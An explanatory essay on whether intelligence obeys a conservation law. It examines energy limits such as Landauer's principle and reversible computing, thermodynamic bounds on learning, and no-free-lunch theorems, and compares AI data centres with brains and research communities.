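# Is intelligence conserved? Physical limits on thinking machines, and the efficiency of AI compared with human research communities

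## What a law of conservation of intelligence would have to say

Conservation of intelligence is a loose name for the idea that more intelligence always requires a matching amount of energy, information or earlier human effort. The everyday version starts by comparing power use. The human brain perceives, remembers, learns and moves a body on about 20 watts, as Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, while a large AI data centre needs hundreds of megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts). The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle tops the November 2026 ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much power as some 52 million brains. If food powers thought in one case and electricity powers it in the other, perhaps energy converts to intelligence at a fixed rate.

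A data centre and a brain are only loosely comparable. A data centre can run many separate jobs at once for many users, so it is not equivalent to one mind. The brain's energy use also changes little with mental effort. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed measurements of the brain's metabolism and concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest.

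In the essay *Smartness is a zero-sum game*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr proposes, with some irony, a "Law of the Conservation of Intelligence", under which the world holds a fixed amount of intelligence and smart gadgets only move it out of people's heads. The phrase has no theorem or founding paper behind it. Carr's example is a sensor ring that warns gas grill owners when the propane runs low. Owners used to learn to judge how full a tank was by lifting or tapping it, but with the ring they never learn to.

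Related proposals use more physics but are little more convincing. *The Nature of Intelligence* (2023) hypothesises that processes which consume energy to reduce entropy (roughly, disorder) exactly balance those that increase it. It equates the entropy-reducing processes with intelligence and defines an "intelligence constant" as the entropy removed per unit of energy. But under the second law of thermodynamics, which the paper itself cites, the entropy of an isolated system rises rather than staying constant. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, proposed a "law of conservation of information" under which natural causes cannot generate a certain kind of complex order. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) replies that the second law already covers this case, since order does not come from less order and living things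 get theirs from outside, as high-grade energy from the sun. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) states that no unified account yet links physical law to the computational properties associated with intelligence.

### What physics asks of a conserved quantity

Richard Feynman's lecture *Conservation of Energy* explains the idea with a child who owns 28 indestructible blocks. Every evening the mother counts 28. One day she finds only 26, but the window was open and two blocks lie outside. Another day there are 30, because a friend came round and left some of his. She shuts the window and keeps the friend out. Later some blocks vanish into a toy box she may not open, so she weighs the box, which weighs 16 ounces when empty, and allows three ounces a block. Others sink into dirty bathwater, where each one raises the level by a quarter of an inch from its usual six. Her accounts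 now read:

blocks seen + (weight of box − 16 oz) / 3 oz + (height of water − 6 in) / ¼ in = 28

Feynman adds that energy has no blocks, only a formula for each form it takes, and that the total is always the same.

A conservation law therefore needs a quantity that people can calculate in each of its forms, a closed system, and a total that stays constant through every change inside that system. All three requirements are hard to meet for intelligence. The most familiar measure, IQ, compares a person with a group, and average IQ stays constant only because test-makers keep resetting the group's average to 100. Carr argues that the long rise in raw IQ scores was a redistribution, in which people got better at abstract analogies and worse at mending tractors. Showing that the total stayed fixed would require a way to measure both skills in the same units, which the essay doesn't provide. The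 systems aren't closed either, because societies take in sunlight and fuel, and AI developers take in chips, electricity and an enormous quantity of text.

### The copying test

A simple case challenges any claim that total intelligence is fixed. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model each time somebody gives it a question or a job. Animals do not separate the two. In *The Physics of Intelligence*, the writer Venkatesh Rao points out that a person bitten by one dog must apply the lesson to the next dog, and cannot wait to train on a thousand.

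Because a trained model's parameters are only numbers, their owner can copy them onto a second set of machines. The two copies can then do twice as much work without anyone repeating the training, at least on jobs that do not depend on each other. A second surgeon, by contrast, has to go through medical school just as the first did. In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author takes copying for granted, saying that if anyone knew the brain's algorithms, about 1,000 graphics chips could run some 1,000 instances of one shared brain-sized network on roughly a megawatt.

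The claim that the world's total capacity for intellectual work is fixed fails this test, and so does the claim that each new unit of capacity requires a matching amount of new human effort. Carr's version also fails, because the factory can sell another sensor ring to someone who could never judge a tank by its weight, and that buyer loses nothing.

Copying intelligence does not rule out some weaker claims. Each use of intelligence may still require physical resources, since a second copy needs its own chips and electricity. Two identical copies also hold no more knowledge than one, so copying does not settle whether anyone can create knowledge without putting in matching information.

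### A floor under the price

A conservation law is an equality, but most of the claims that survive are inequalities. They set a minimum on the resources a task requires, and actual use can be any amount above it. The ban on perpetual motion is a limit of this kind, and it never stopped engineers from building engines that did far more work with the same amount of coal.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has used that ban as a model for thinking about AI. The blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion", although a footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity". In the slides of a later talk, *Information and Intelligence* (2026), Lawrence asks what statement about intelligence would correspond to the second law, and the slides contain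 both kinds of mathematics. One line is an inequality, the minimum heat for erasing one bit of information:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Another is a true conservation statement:

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N = C

Here each h is the entropy of one variable, meaning the uncertainty about its value, in an imaginary system that no outside observer can look into or disturb. The total uncertainty, C, stays constant because Lawrence makes that an axiom of the system. Nothing in the slides converts this total into intelligence, and Lawrence says in the 2025 post that the work is still a long way from its goal.

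Fagan defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it processes irreversibly. This is a ratio, like miles per gallon, and a better design can raise it. To derive a conservation law from this definition, one would have to show that every system, brain or machine, is limited to the same ratio.

### The claims, and the view against them

Four claims share the conviction that intelligence never comes cheaply, and they disagree about what the payment consists of.

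1. Energy. Thinking means handling information, and physics sets a minimum energy cost on that (the Landauer limit, the same kT ln 2 of heat for each erased bit). A stronger version, which *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* defends for present-day semiconductors, holds that a superintelligent machine would need far more energy than civilisation can supply.
2. Information. Learning only passes on what was already present in the data or in the design of the learner. A model that learned from human writing would then contain, at most, what people had put there.
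3. Total cost. A person also needs years of food, care and schooling before doing any skilled work, a comparison that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has drawn in public. Once everything is on the bill, the claim goes, people and AI cost about the same for the same results.
4. Communities. No individual could work out modern medicine or build a microchip alone, so high intelligence belongs to societies that divide up and store knowledge. An AI model then borrows a society's intelligence, and the fair comparison is with a whole research community and everything it spends.

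The opposing view is that brains and chips both work so far from any physical limit that better algorithms, better hardware and easy copying could still bring very large gains. Its boldest form is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad (2024) rejects this hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that it rests on undersupported assumptions about growth.

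### Units, and where to draw the line

Testing these claims requires a few units and terms. A joule is a unit of energy. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as one multiplication. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

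A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* appeared, drew 21 million watts and performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The brain's daily energy would run Frontier for about 0.08 seconds, enough for 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 8.6 × 10²² a day. On those figures, the brain does about 600,000 times as much computation per joule as Frontier.

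The arithmetic is correct, but the figure for the brain is uncertain. Neurons do not multiply decimal numbers, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that FLOP per second may be the wrong measure for a nervous system. Frontier also no longer represents the newest AI hardware.

The choice of what to count is even less firm. An accounting boundary is the stated line between what a comparison includes and what it leaves out, and moving it can change the answer by more than most engineering advances do. The 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle cover computing hardware only. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI multiplies by a default factor of about 1.2 for operators such as Amazon, which gives roughly 1,240 megawatts. A brain also needs a body. The LessWrong comment on brain-sized networks puts each instance at about a kilowatt, 100 times less efficient than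 a brain but only 10 times less efficient than a whole person, which implies about 100 watts per person. Including cooling and bodies changes New Carlisle's equivalent from 52 million brains to about 12 million people. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the models, make the chips, grow the food or heat the schools. The same comment adds that human workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy they use, so comparing money gives a very different result from comparing energy.

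### Two definitions of intelligence

The other half of the comparison is how much intelligence the energy produces, and intelligence has no agreed definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), one of several recent attempts, defines it in terms of the ability to benefit from prediction. Two older definitions matter most here because they differ on whether to count the resources used.

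Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as performance across a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simple worlds count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, which makes this a yardstick for theory and not a test that one could sit. Legg and Hutter considered writing limited resources into the definition and called the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as an important but separate matter: how much intelligence a system delivers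 per unit of computation.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knew or had built in at the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the tasks. It treats skill as the output of intelligence. Chollet argues that unless a measure accounts for priors and experience, a developer could use unlimited practice or built-in knowledge to reach any level of skill with a system that generalises to almost nothing.

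Suppose two systems with the same priors score equally well on the same range of tasks. The first learned from a hundred examples and uses ten watt-hours per task. The second needed a million examples but uses one watt-hour per task. Under Legg and Hutter's approach, their performance is equal, and the second is ten times as efficient if efficiency means energy in use. Under Chollet's, the first ranks higher because it learned from fewer examples, regardless of energy use. The two approaches partly agree, since learning fast inside each environment also raises an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's. But knowledge the agent had at the start counts fully toward that score, while Chollet's measure discounts it.

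*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) reports both quantities separately: adaptive reach, the share of environments in which a system succeeds, and acquisition efficiency, the useful structure it gains per unit of energy dissipated. In a toy calculation, each situation contains one bit that determines the right action and one bit of noise. An agent that learns the rule and an agent that memorises every combination both answer perfectly in training, using 16 and 24 units of energy respectively. In new environments with varying amounts of noise, the rule learner's reach is 1.00 and the memoriser's is 0.54. If the rule learner is then prevented from learning more, its acquisition efficiency drops to zero but its reach stays at 1.00. A finished AI model running in a data centre likewise gains no new structure but keeps its reach.

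Neither definition gives a quantity that can be added up across systems, as a conservation law requires. Two copies of a model do not have twice the learning efficiency of one, just as two identical cars do not have twice the fuel economy of one. Legg and Hutter's score likewise applies to a single agent. Anyone who claims that intelligence is conserved therefore has to specify some other quantity that does add up, such as joules spent, bits held or work done.

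## The view that physics sets a minimum energy price on intelligence

Energy and information are the most promising quantities for a conservation claim, because the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, already links them. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, but it isn't enough to establish the minimum energy that a mind of a given ability needs to run. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have tried to establish that minimum.

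### Why forgetting gives off heat

Landauer (1961), a physicist at IBM, pictured a one-bit memory in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* as a particle in a landscape with two valleys. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right, and the ridge between them keeps the particle in place. Landauer asked what it takes to reset the bit to 1, whatever its earlier value.

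Someone who knows where the particle is can do this with no net use of energy. If it is already on the right, they leave it alone. If it is on the left, they push it over the ridge and recover the energy of the push by braking it on the way down. But a computer normally applies the same procedure regardless of where the particle is. Landauer showed that in a frictionless device, no single push can work for both starting positions. The laws of mechanics also hold in reverse, so if one push brought the particle from two starting points to the same resting place, the reversed motion would have to lead from one place to two, which those laws don't allow. Friction makes the reset easy but produces heat.

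The amount of heat can be calculated by counting states. The entropy of a system is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the device has w possible arrangements when the particle is in a particular valley.

1. Before the reset the particle could be in either valley, so the entropy is k ln 2w.
2. After the reset it is certainly on the right, and the entropy is k ln w.
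3. The memory has therefore lost k ln 2w − k ln w = k ln 2 of entropy.
4. By the second law the total cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Hence Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and clearing a gigabyte of unknown data must release at least about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Landauer adds that the reasoning doesn't guarantee that any real device can reach the minimum.

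The minimum energy depends on how much information a computation loses, and the number of memory cells or steps matters only if it changes that amount. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. With random inputs, 2 bits of uncertainty go in and about 0.81 come out, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Resetting a row of cells that all hold 1 loses no information, so a reset designed for that case can use no energy. A reset designed for unknown data will still waste energy on the same row. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) compares this waste to letting a gas expand without doing any work and then using energy to compress it again.

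### Computing without erasing

Landauer noticed a possible way to avoid this minimum but doubted that it would work. If a gate's output always contains enough information to identify its inputs, the gate loses nothing. But a long program made of these gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and every AND needs a cell already set to 0 to hold its result. Setting all those cells to 0 before the run is itself a reset, so the heat would be released while loading the program instead of while running it.

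Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear the history that a reversible computation leaves behind. The machine runs the program forwards, recording every step on a spare tape, and copies the answer onto a blank tape. It then runs the program backwards, using the history to undo each step, until the history tape is blank and only the input and the answer remain. This works because the history duplicates information that the machine holds elsewhere. A tape of random data could not be cleared this way. Copying is also reversible, provided that the destination starts blank. Bennett writes it as y := y + x, which puts the value of x into an empty register y, and y := y − x undoes it.

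The escape costs memory, time or both. Researchers study the trade-off with a game, which *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes. They cut the original program into equal segments and let a pebble stand for a saved checkpoint at the end of a segment. A player may place or remove a pebble only if the previous segment has one, because a machine needs the earlier state both to compute the next state and to un-compute it. (The first segment needs only the input, which is always there.)

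An ordinary computer running a program of 1,024 segments runs each segment once and overwrites earlier results as it goes. Bennett's 1973 method saves a checkpoint, called a pebble, after each segment and then removes all but the last. Placing or removing a pebble takes one segment run, so the method needs 2,047 runs and room for 1,024 checkpoints. Another strategy uses less memory by working in halves. It advances two segments in three moves, placing a pebble on the first, placing one on the second, and removing the first. It advances four segments by doing the same with blocks of two, which takes nine moves, and each further doubling triples the number of moves. Reaching segment 1,024 takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 moves, about 58 times as many as the ordinary computer needs, but never more than 11 checkpoints at once.

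Larger blocks reduce the extra time needed. For a program that takes time T and memory S, Bennett's improved 1989 method takes time of order T^(1+ε) and memory of order S log T, according to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017). The designer can make ε as small as they like, but a smaller ε raises the constant that multiplies the memory. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* covers the whole range between this method and the 1973 one.

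Most reversible machines must also run slowly. When an outside mechanism drives a device through its steps while heat jostles the parts, the heat released per step is proportional to the driving force and approaches zero only as the speed does. Bennett notes that a hypothetical computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls avoids this limit, but only in complete isolation from noise. In a more realistic example from biology, some of the chemical reactions that copy DNA into RNA appear to be reversible in practice.

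According to Bennett, the objection to Landauer's principle with the most merit comes from the philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton. They argue that the principle depends on the second law of thermodynamics and so cannot be used as an independent defence of it. This is a problem for anyone who uses the principle to explain why Maxwell's demon fails (the demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones to get useful work without expending energy). Even if they are right, the minimum energy needed to erase information is as secure as the second law.

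A disagreement about when Maxwell's demon must dissipate heat has more bearing on learning. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) places the dissipation at the moment of observation. If that were right, a learner would dissipate heat as it took in data, even with plenty of blank memory. Bennett replies to earlier versions of this view with explicit models of devices that measure reversibly, and places the dissipation later, when two possible histories merge into one. Those models obey the usual rules of thermodynamic thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on those who say that observation always dissipates heat.

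### Energy as a speed limit

Quantum mechanics adds a limit on speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied the limit to a one-kilogram computer that could use all its mass-energy, mc², for computing, and got about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

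This limit rules out infinitely fast thought in a finite machine, but it does not set a minimum amount of energy that a calculation must consume. The machine must contain the energy but need not use it up, much as a pendulum needs energy to swing and still has it after the swing.

Xu and Li (2025) conflate the two kinds of limit in *Information Physics of Intelligence*. They start from a speed limit under which energy multiplied by time must exceed a constant κ for each distinguishable change. They then set κ equal to kT ln 2 and conclude that transmitting I bits without loss dissipates at least I × kT ln 2 of heat. But κ is measured in joule-seconds and kT ln 2 in joules, so the two cannot be equal. They also treat committing a bit to memory as if it were erasing one, but writing to a blank register need not dissipate any heat. Their "Energy-Time-Space conservation law" is a lower bound,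 not an equality.

### What it costs to remember the wrong things

Computing and learning are different activities, and a learner might face costs that a calculator does not. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied any physical system that responds to a changing signal from its surroundings, from a single molecule upwards. At each moment the system's state carries some information about the present value of the signal, its memory. It also carries some information about the next value, its predictive power. When the signal changes, the average energy wasted is

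W_diss = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

with both quantities in bits. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia".

For example, suppose a signal is either high or low and keeps its value from one step to the next 90% of the time. A system that mirrors the signal exactly has one bit of memory. Of that bit, 0.53 bits is information about the next value, and storing the other 0.47 bits wastes 1.35 × 10⁻²¹ joules at every step. The waste would rise to the full Landauer amount if the signal were a fair coin toss, because the memory would predict nothing, and it would fall to zero if the signal never changed.

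The equation holds for each change of the signal, but over a whole run the total nostalgia is only a lower bound on the waste, because the system also loses energy as it settles between changes. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) calculated both quantities for simple models and found that the bound is tight when the system settles quickly and the surroundings drive it strongly. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) gives a related result for machines that generate a pattern, which must dissipate energy for any information about the pattern's past that they store, never use to generate its future, and later discard.

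These results connect heat with the quality of a model of the world, which is much closer to intelligence than a single memory cell is. But they set a minimum amount of heat for useless memory, not for accurate prediction. A system can also avoid producing this heat by remembering nothing, as a rock roughly does, so Still and colleagues conclude only that systems that keep a memory must predict to be as energy-efficient as possible. The derivation also assumes that the system does not influence the signal, which excludes animals and robots that change their surroundings.

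### The price of learning a label

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, analysed learning itself in a model of one neuron. The neuron receives patterns of firing and silence from its neighbours and must learn for each pattern whether to fire. It does this by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights, while heat jostles them at random. Goldt and Seifert measured learning by how much the neuron's response reveals about the correct one, and proved that

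information learned ≤ rise in the entropy of the weights + heat released

in units where k and T are 1. Dividing the left side by the right gives an efficiency that can never exceed 1.

The two terms on the right can replace each other. In the simplest case, one weight learning one example, the heat is ν²(e^(−τ) + τ − 1)/τ², where ν sets how strongly the learning rule pushes the weight and τ is the time over which the push builds up. A sudden push releases ν²/2 of heat. If the push builds up over 100 times the weight's natural settling time, the heat falls to a fiftieth of that. If learning is infinitely slow, the heat vanishes and only the rise in the entropy of the weights remains on the right.

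With many examples and a simple "fire together, wire together" learning rule, the efficiency stays below 1 even in the slow limit, because the rule makes imperfect use of the examples. The proof covers any learning rule that works without feedback. But the correct responses in this task are independent coin tosses with no pattern behind them, so the neuron can only memorise them. A learner that found one simple rule behind a million examples would need to store very little, so the minimum energy set by the inequality would be very small.

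### The closed-cycle bound

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, extended this work to the structure behind the data. Their learner has an internal state, such as the parameters of a model. Its surroundings have a hidden structure, such as the layout of a maze or the causes of a disease, which the learner can discover only through data. ΔI is the number of bits about that structure that the learner gains in a round of learning. Takahashi and Hayashi call this quantity epiplexity, borrowing a recent term for the structure in data that an observer with limited computation can learn.

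The derivation has two parts. The first is an inequality based on Goldt and Seifert's, which limits how much the learner can take in from the data for a given amount of heat and entropy. The second is a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, by which the learner can't hold more about the hidden structure than it took in from the data. Together they give

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × ΔI − T ΔS

where Q is the heat released and ΔS is the change in the physical entropy of the learner's own memory. In a closed cycle the memory's entropy is the same at the end of a round as at the beginning, so ΔS is zero. Each new bit of structure then costs at least kT ln 2, and no learner can gain more than 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at 300 kelvin.

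The assumptions do much of the work:

- The surroundings stay at one temperature, and the learner's random motions obey the ordinary statistics of a system in contact with a heat bath.
- The learner and the data never change at the same instant.
- The structure reaches the learner only through the data.
- The learner reuses a limited memory, and the accounting boundary takes in whatever it costs to prepare that memory.

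Takahashi and Hayashi call their starting inequality a convenient restatement of Goldt and Seifert's and say that its exact form depends on how one models the learner. They also distinguish the heat a machine releases from the energy it draws. A machine may store some of that energy or pass some on as useful work, and the bound on heat becomes a bound on energy use only when both amounts are small.

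The last assumption is critical, as they prove with their own construction. Suppose the hidden structure is a string of n random bits, and the learner has n memory cells that all hold 0. Wherever the string has a 1, the learner flips the corresponding cell. If the string is 10110010, the cells go from 00000000 to 10110010, and the learner knows all eight bits. Repeating the operation would return the cells to 0, so it is reversible. A slow enough machine can therefore learn all n bits while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

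The general inequality still holds here. The memory went from a known state to one of 2ⁿ equally likely states, so its entropy rose by nk ln 2, and the T ΔS term cancels the energy term for the n bits. The blank cells worked like a battery that someone else had charged. To study a second string, the learner needs either eight more blank cells or a reset of the old ones, which takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Whether learning requires a minimum amount of energy therefore depends on whether the calculation includes the supply of blank memory.

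Even inside a closed boundary, the minimum energy applies to gaining structure, not to using it later. A trained model with fixed parameters learns nothing new while it answers questions, so the bound is zero during that time. Takahashi and Hayashi propose a second measure, for action, called empowerment per joule. It is the number of bits of control an agent has over what it will later observe, divided by the energy the control takes. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control. They suggest that learning and control together are limited to about one bit per kT ln 2 of heat, but describe this as a yardstick, not a universal law.

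### A worked example with two language models

To illustrate such an efficiency, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. Both trained on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the smaller model has a perplexity of 10.83 and the larger one 7.92. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the prediction as uncertain. Its base-2 logarithm gives the bits needed to encode each token, which is 3.44 for the smaller model and 2.98 for the larger.

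The larger model saves about 0.45 bits per token, or 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a test text of a billion tokens. To estimate the training energy, the paper multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, a common estimate of training FLOPs, and assumes the hardware performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule. This gives 2.9 × 10⁹ joules for the smaller model and 7.3 × 10⁹ for the larger. Dividing the bits saved by the extra 4.4 × 10⁹ joules gives about 0.1 bits per joule.

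The figure of 0.1 bits per joule depends on the length of the test text, which was arbitrarily set at a billion tokens. With a million tokens the same two models would score 0.0001 bits per joule, and with a trillion they would score 100. A text of about 3.5 × 10³⁰ tokens would bring them up to the Landauer limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, with no change to the models or their training. The factor of more than 10²¹ between 0.1 and the limit therefore doesn't measure how far AI training falls short of what physics allows.

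The problem is that the numerator measures bits saved on a text, while the physical bound applies to bits stored in the learner. A billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, but the larger model's advantage on a trillion-token text would be 4.5 × 10¹¹ bits, almost 30 times its storage. Savings can exceed storage because a single fact about English, once learned, saves a little on every page the model reads. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the figure depends on their conventions and offer it as an example of how to report such figures. It could still be used to rank two training methods if both were measured with the same test text and energy boundary.

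### Theories that put the price into the definition

Other authors go further and tie intelligence itself to energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system on a list of tasks, gives harder tasks more weight, and divides the system's power use by its total score. From this comes a theorem. A system that works for time τ at temperature T, on hardware that uses F times the minimum energy, has a watts-per-intelligence ratio of at least

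F kT ln 2 / (α τ)

The formula resembles a Landauer limit for intelligence, and almost all of it is sound. A system that performs N irreversible operations must use at least N kT ln 2 of energy, and real hardware uses F times that minimum. The weak point is Perrier's assumption that intelligence can never exceed αN, where α is some positive constant. The theorem follows from that assumption in two lines of algebra. Without it, a system could raise its intelligence score while N stayed the same or fell, and the ratio of energy to intelligence would have no minimum.

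Perrier defends the assumption by arguing that planning involves imagining several possible futures and then merging or overwriting them, which is irreversible. Ordinary programs do work this way, but Bennett's method can convert them into programs that keep a record, later undo it, and end with the same plan. Perrier also gives no value for α, described as an algorithmic yield. A better algorithm would raise it, so the supposed energy minimum falls as software improves. Two further theorems include the complexity of the system's internal states but rely on the same kind of assumption. Directly combining the inequalities in the first theorem's proof cancels the complexity and limits intelligence per watt to ατ/(kT ln 2). Perrier acknowledges that the link between irreversible computing and intelligence is assumed and that its generality is unclear.

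Fagan's derivation concerns erasure. Landauer's argument assumes that the resulting entropy leaves a device as heat. Fagan extends it to devices that export some other conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, provided that each stored value sits in a stable state and the device changes slowly. Fagan connects this result to intelligence only by defining intelligence as a ratio of work to irreversibly processed information. The result sets no limit on that ratio. For the same work, the ratio grows without bound as erasure approaches zero.

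The ratio is undefined at exactly zero. Fagan argues that a fully reversible agent could have no lasting effect on the world and so can't have a meaningful finite intelligence. A reversible computer that copies its answer onto a blank tape is a counterexample, because the answer remains on the tape after the computer undoes everything else.

The numerator is also a problem because it counts the large consequences of small interventions. Fagan gives the example of one flipped bit that triggers a big automated action. An ideal timer in a quarry, for instance, could erase a single bit and set off a tonne of TNT, releasing about 4 × 10⁹ joules. If the goal is to break rock, the timer scores some 6 × 10⁹ joules per nat of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The engineer who spent a week deciding where to drill scores far lower for the same blast.

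*Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026) offers a reason why learning in particular should require erasure. Models that memorise their training data do badly on new data, so developers use techniques that make a model drop detail, such as steadily pulling its parameters towards zero. The paper argues that generalising requires forgetting, that forgetting is erasure, and that erasure uses energy. The first claim is plausible for the usual training methods. The second confuses leaving a detail out of the model with erasing it, since the detail can remain in the training text stored on a disk.

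The minimum energy is also tiny. The Pythia models' 300 billion training tokens hold at most about 5 × 10¹² bits, if each token is one of some 50,000 possibilities. Erasing all those bits would release at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

### The step from bits to intelligence

Erasing bits releases heat, but this sets a minimum energy for intelligence only if every system with a given level of intelligence must erase at least a certain number of bits. Perrier assumes something like this, and none of the other theories proves it. There is good reason to doubt that it holds in general. Bennett's method turns any deterministic program into one that gives the same answers without erasing anything along the way. On a measure like Legg and Hutter's, which depends only on what an agent does, the two versions get the same score in any environment where slower responses make no difference.

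A machine that proves theorems and prints each proof under the statement it was given loses no information, because the page contains both the question and the answer. Landauer's argument therefore sets no minimum energy for the search. If the machine must later clear the page for reuse, erasing a proof of a million characters, at eight bits each, uses at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This minimum depends on the length of the proof, not the difficulty of the theorem, so it is the same whether the proof took a minute or a century to find.

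Dissipating energy doesn't guarantee intelligence either. Hurricanes and flames dissipate energy and maintain a kind of order. Djordjevic's toy calculation includes a rule learner, an agent that memorises every combination, and a third agent that stores only the irrelevant bit. The third agent uses 16 units of energy, the same as the rule learner, but succeeds in none of the new environments. Djordjevic concludes that a thermodynamic measure can't define intelligence until somebody specifies which internal structure is useful, and for what.

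A minimum energy that rose with a problem's difficulty would have to come from limits on time and memory. A machine with a deadline can't run arbitrarily slowly, and a machine with little memory can't keep its whole history, so on a hard enough problem it has to give off heat, either by erasing information or by running quickly. The amount of heat would depend on the best possible algorithm for the problem and on the friction in the hardware. None of these theories derives such a minimum for any general measure of intelligence.

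## The view that learning cannot create information

If physics sets no useful lower limit on the resources intelligence requires, information theory might. A new language model starts as random numbers. Any later difference from those numbers comes from its training text, its designers' choices, and the people who wrote example answers or rated its attempts. Training is a program, and a program's output depends entirely on its input. On this view, a model only rearranges what people already knew, and no amount of electricity can give it more information than they put in.

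The view draws on theorems about how well a learner can do on cases it has not seen, and on theorems about how many bits any process can get out of its input.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that a learner's success in some situations always comes with equal failure in others. David Wolpert published closely related results in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them using an example about breakfast.

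A bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. An unknown rule decides which kinds are tasty (T) and which are not (N). A learner has tried six kinds, all of them N, and must predict the other two. Four rules fit these results, one for each way of labelling the last two bowls. The table shows how many of the two predictions each of three learners gets right.

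| True labels of the last two bowls | Pattern-follower predicts N, N | Contrarian predicts T, T | Splitter predicts N, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| N, T | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T, N | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T, T | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one correct answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin. The result would be the same if the six known bowls had not all been N. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules and 64 possible labellings of the six bowls, and each labelling leaves four rules and a table like this one. So over all 256 rules, every learner is right half the time on bowls it has not tried.

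Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hide part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that best predicts the hidden part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) points out that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst method, does just as well when averaged over all possible functions. Likewise, a program that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by walking uphill does as well, averaged over all possible landscapes, as one that walks downhill.

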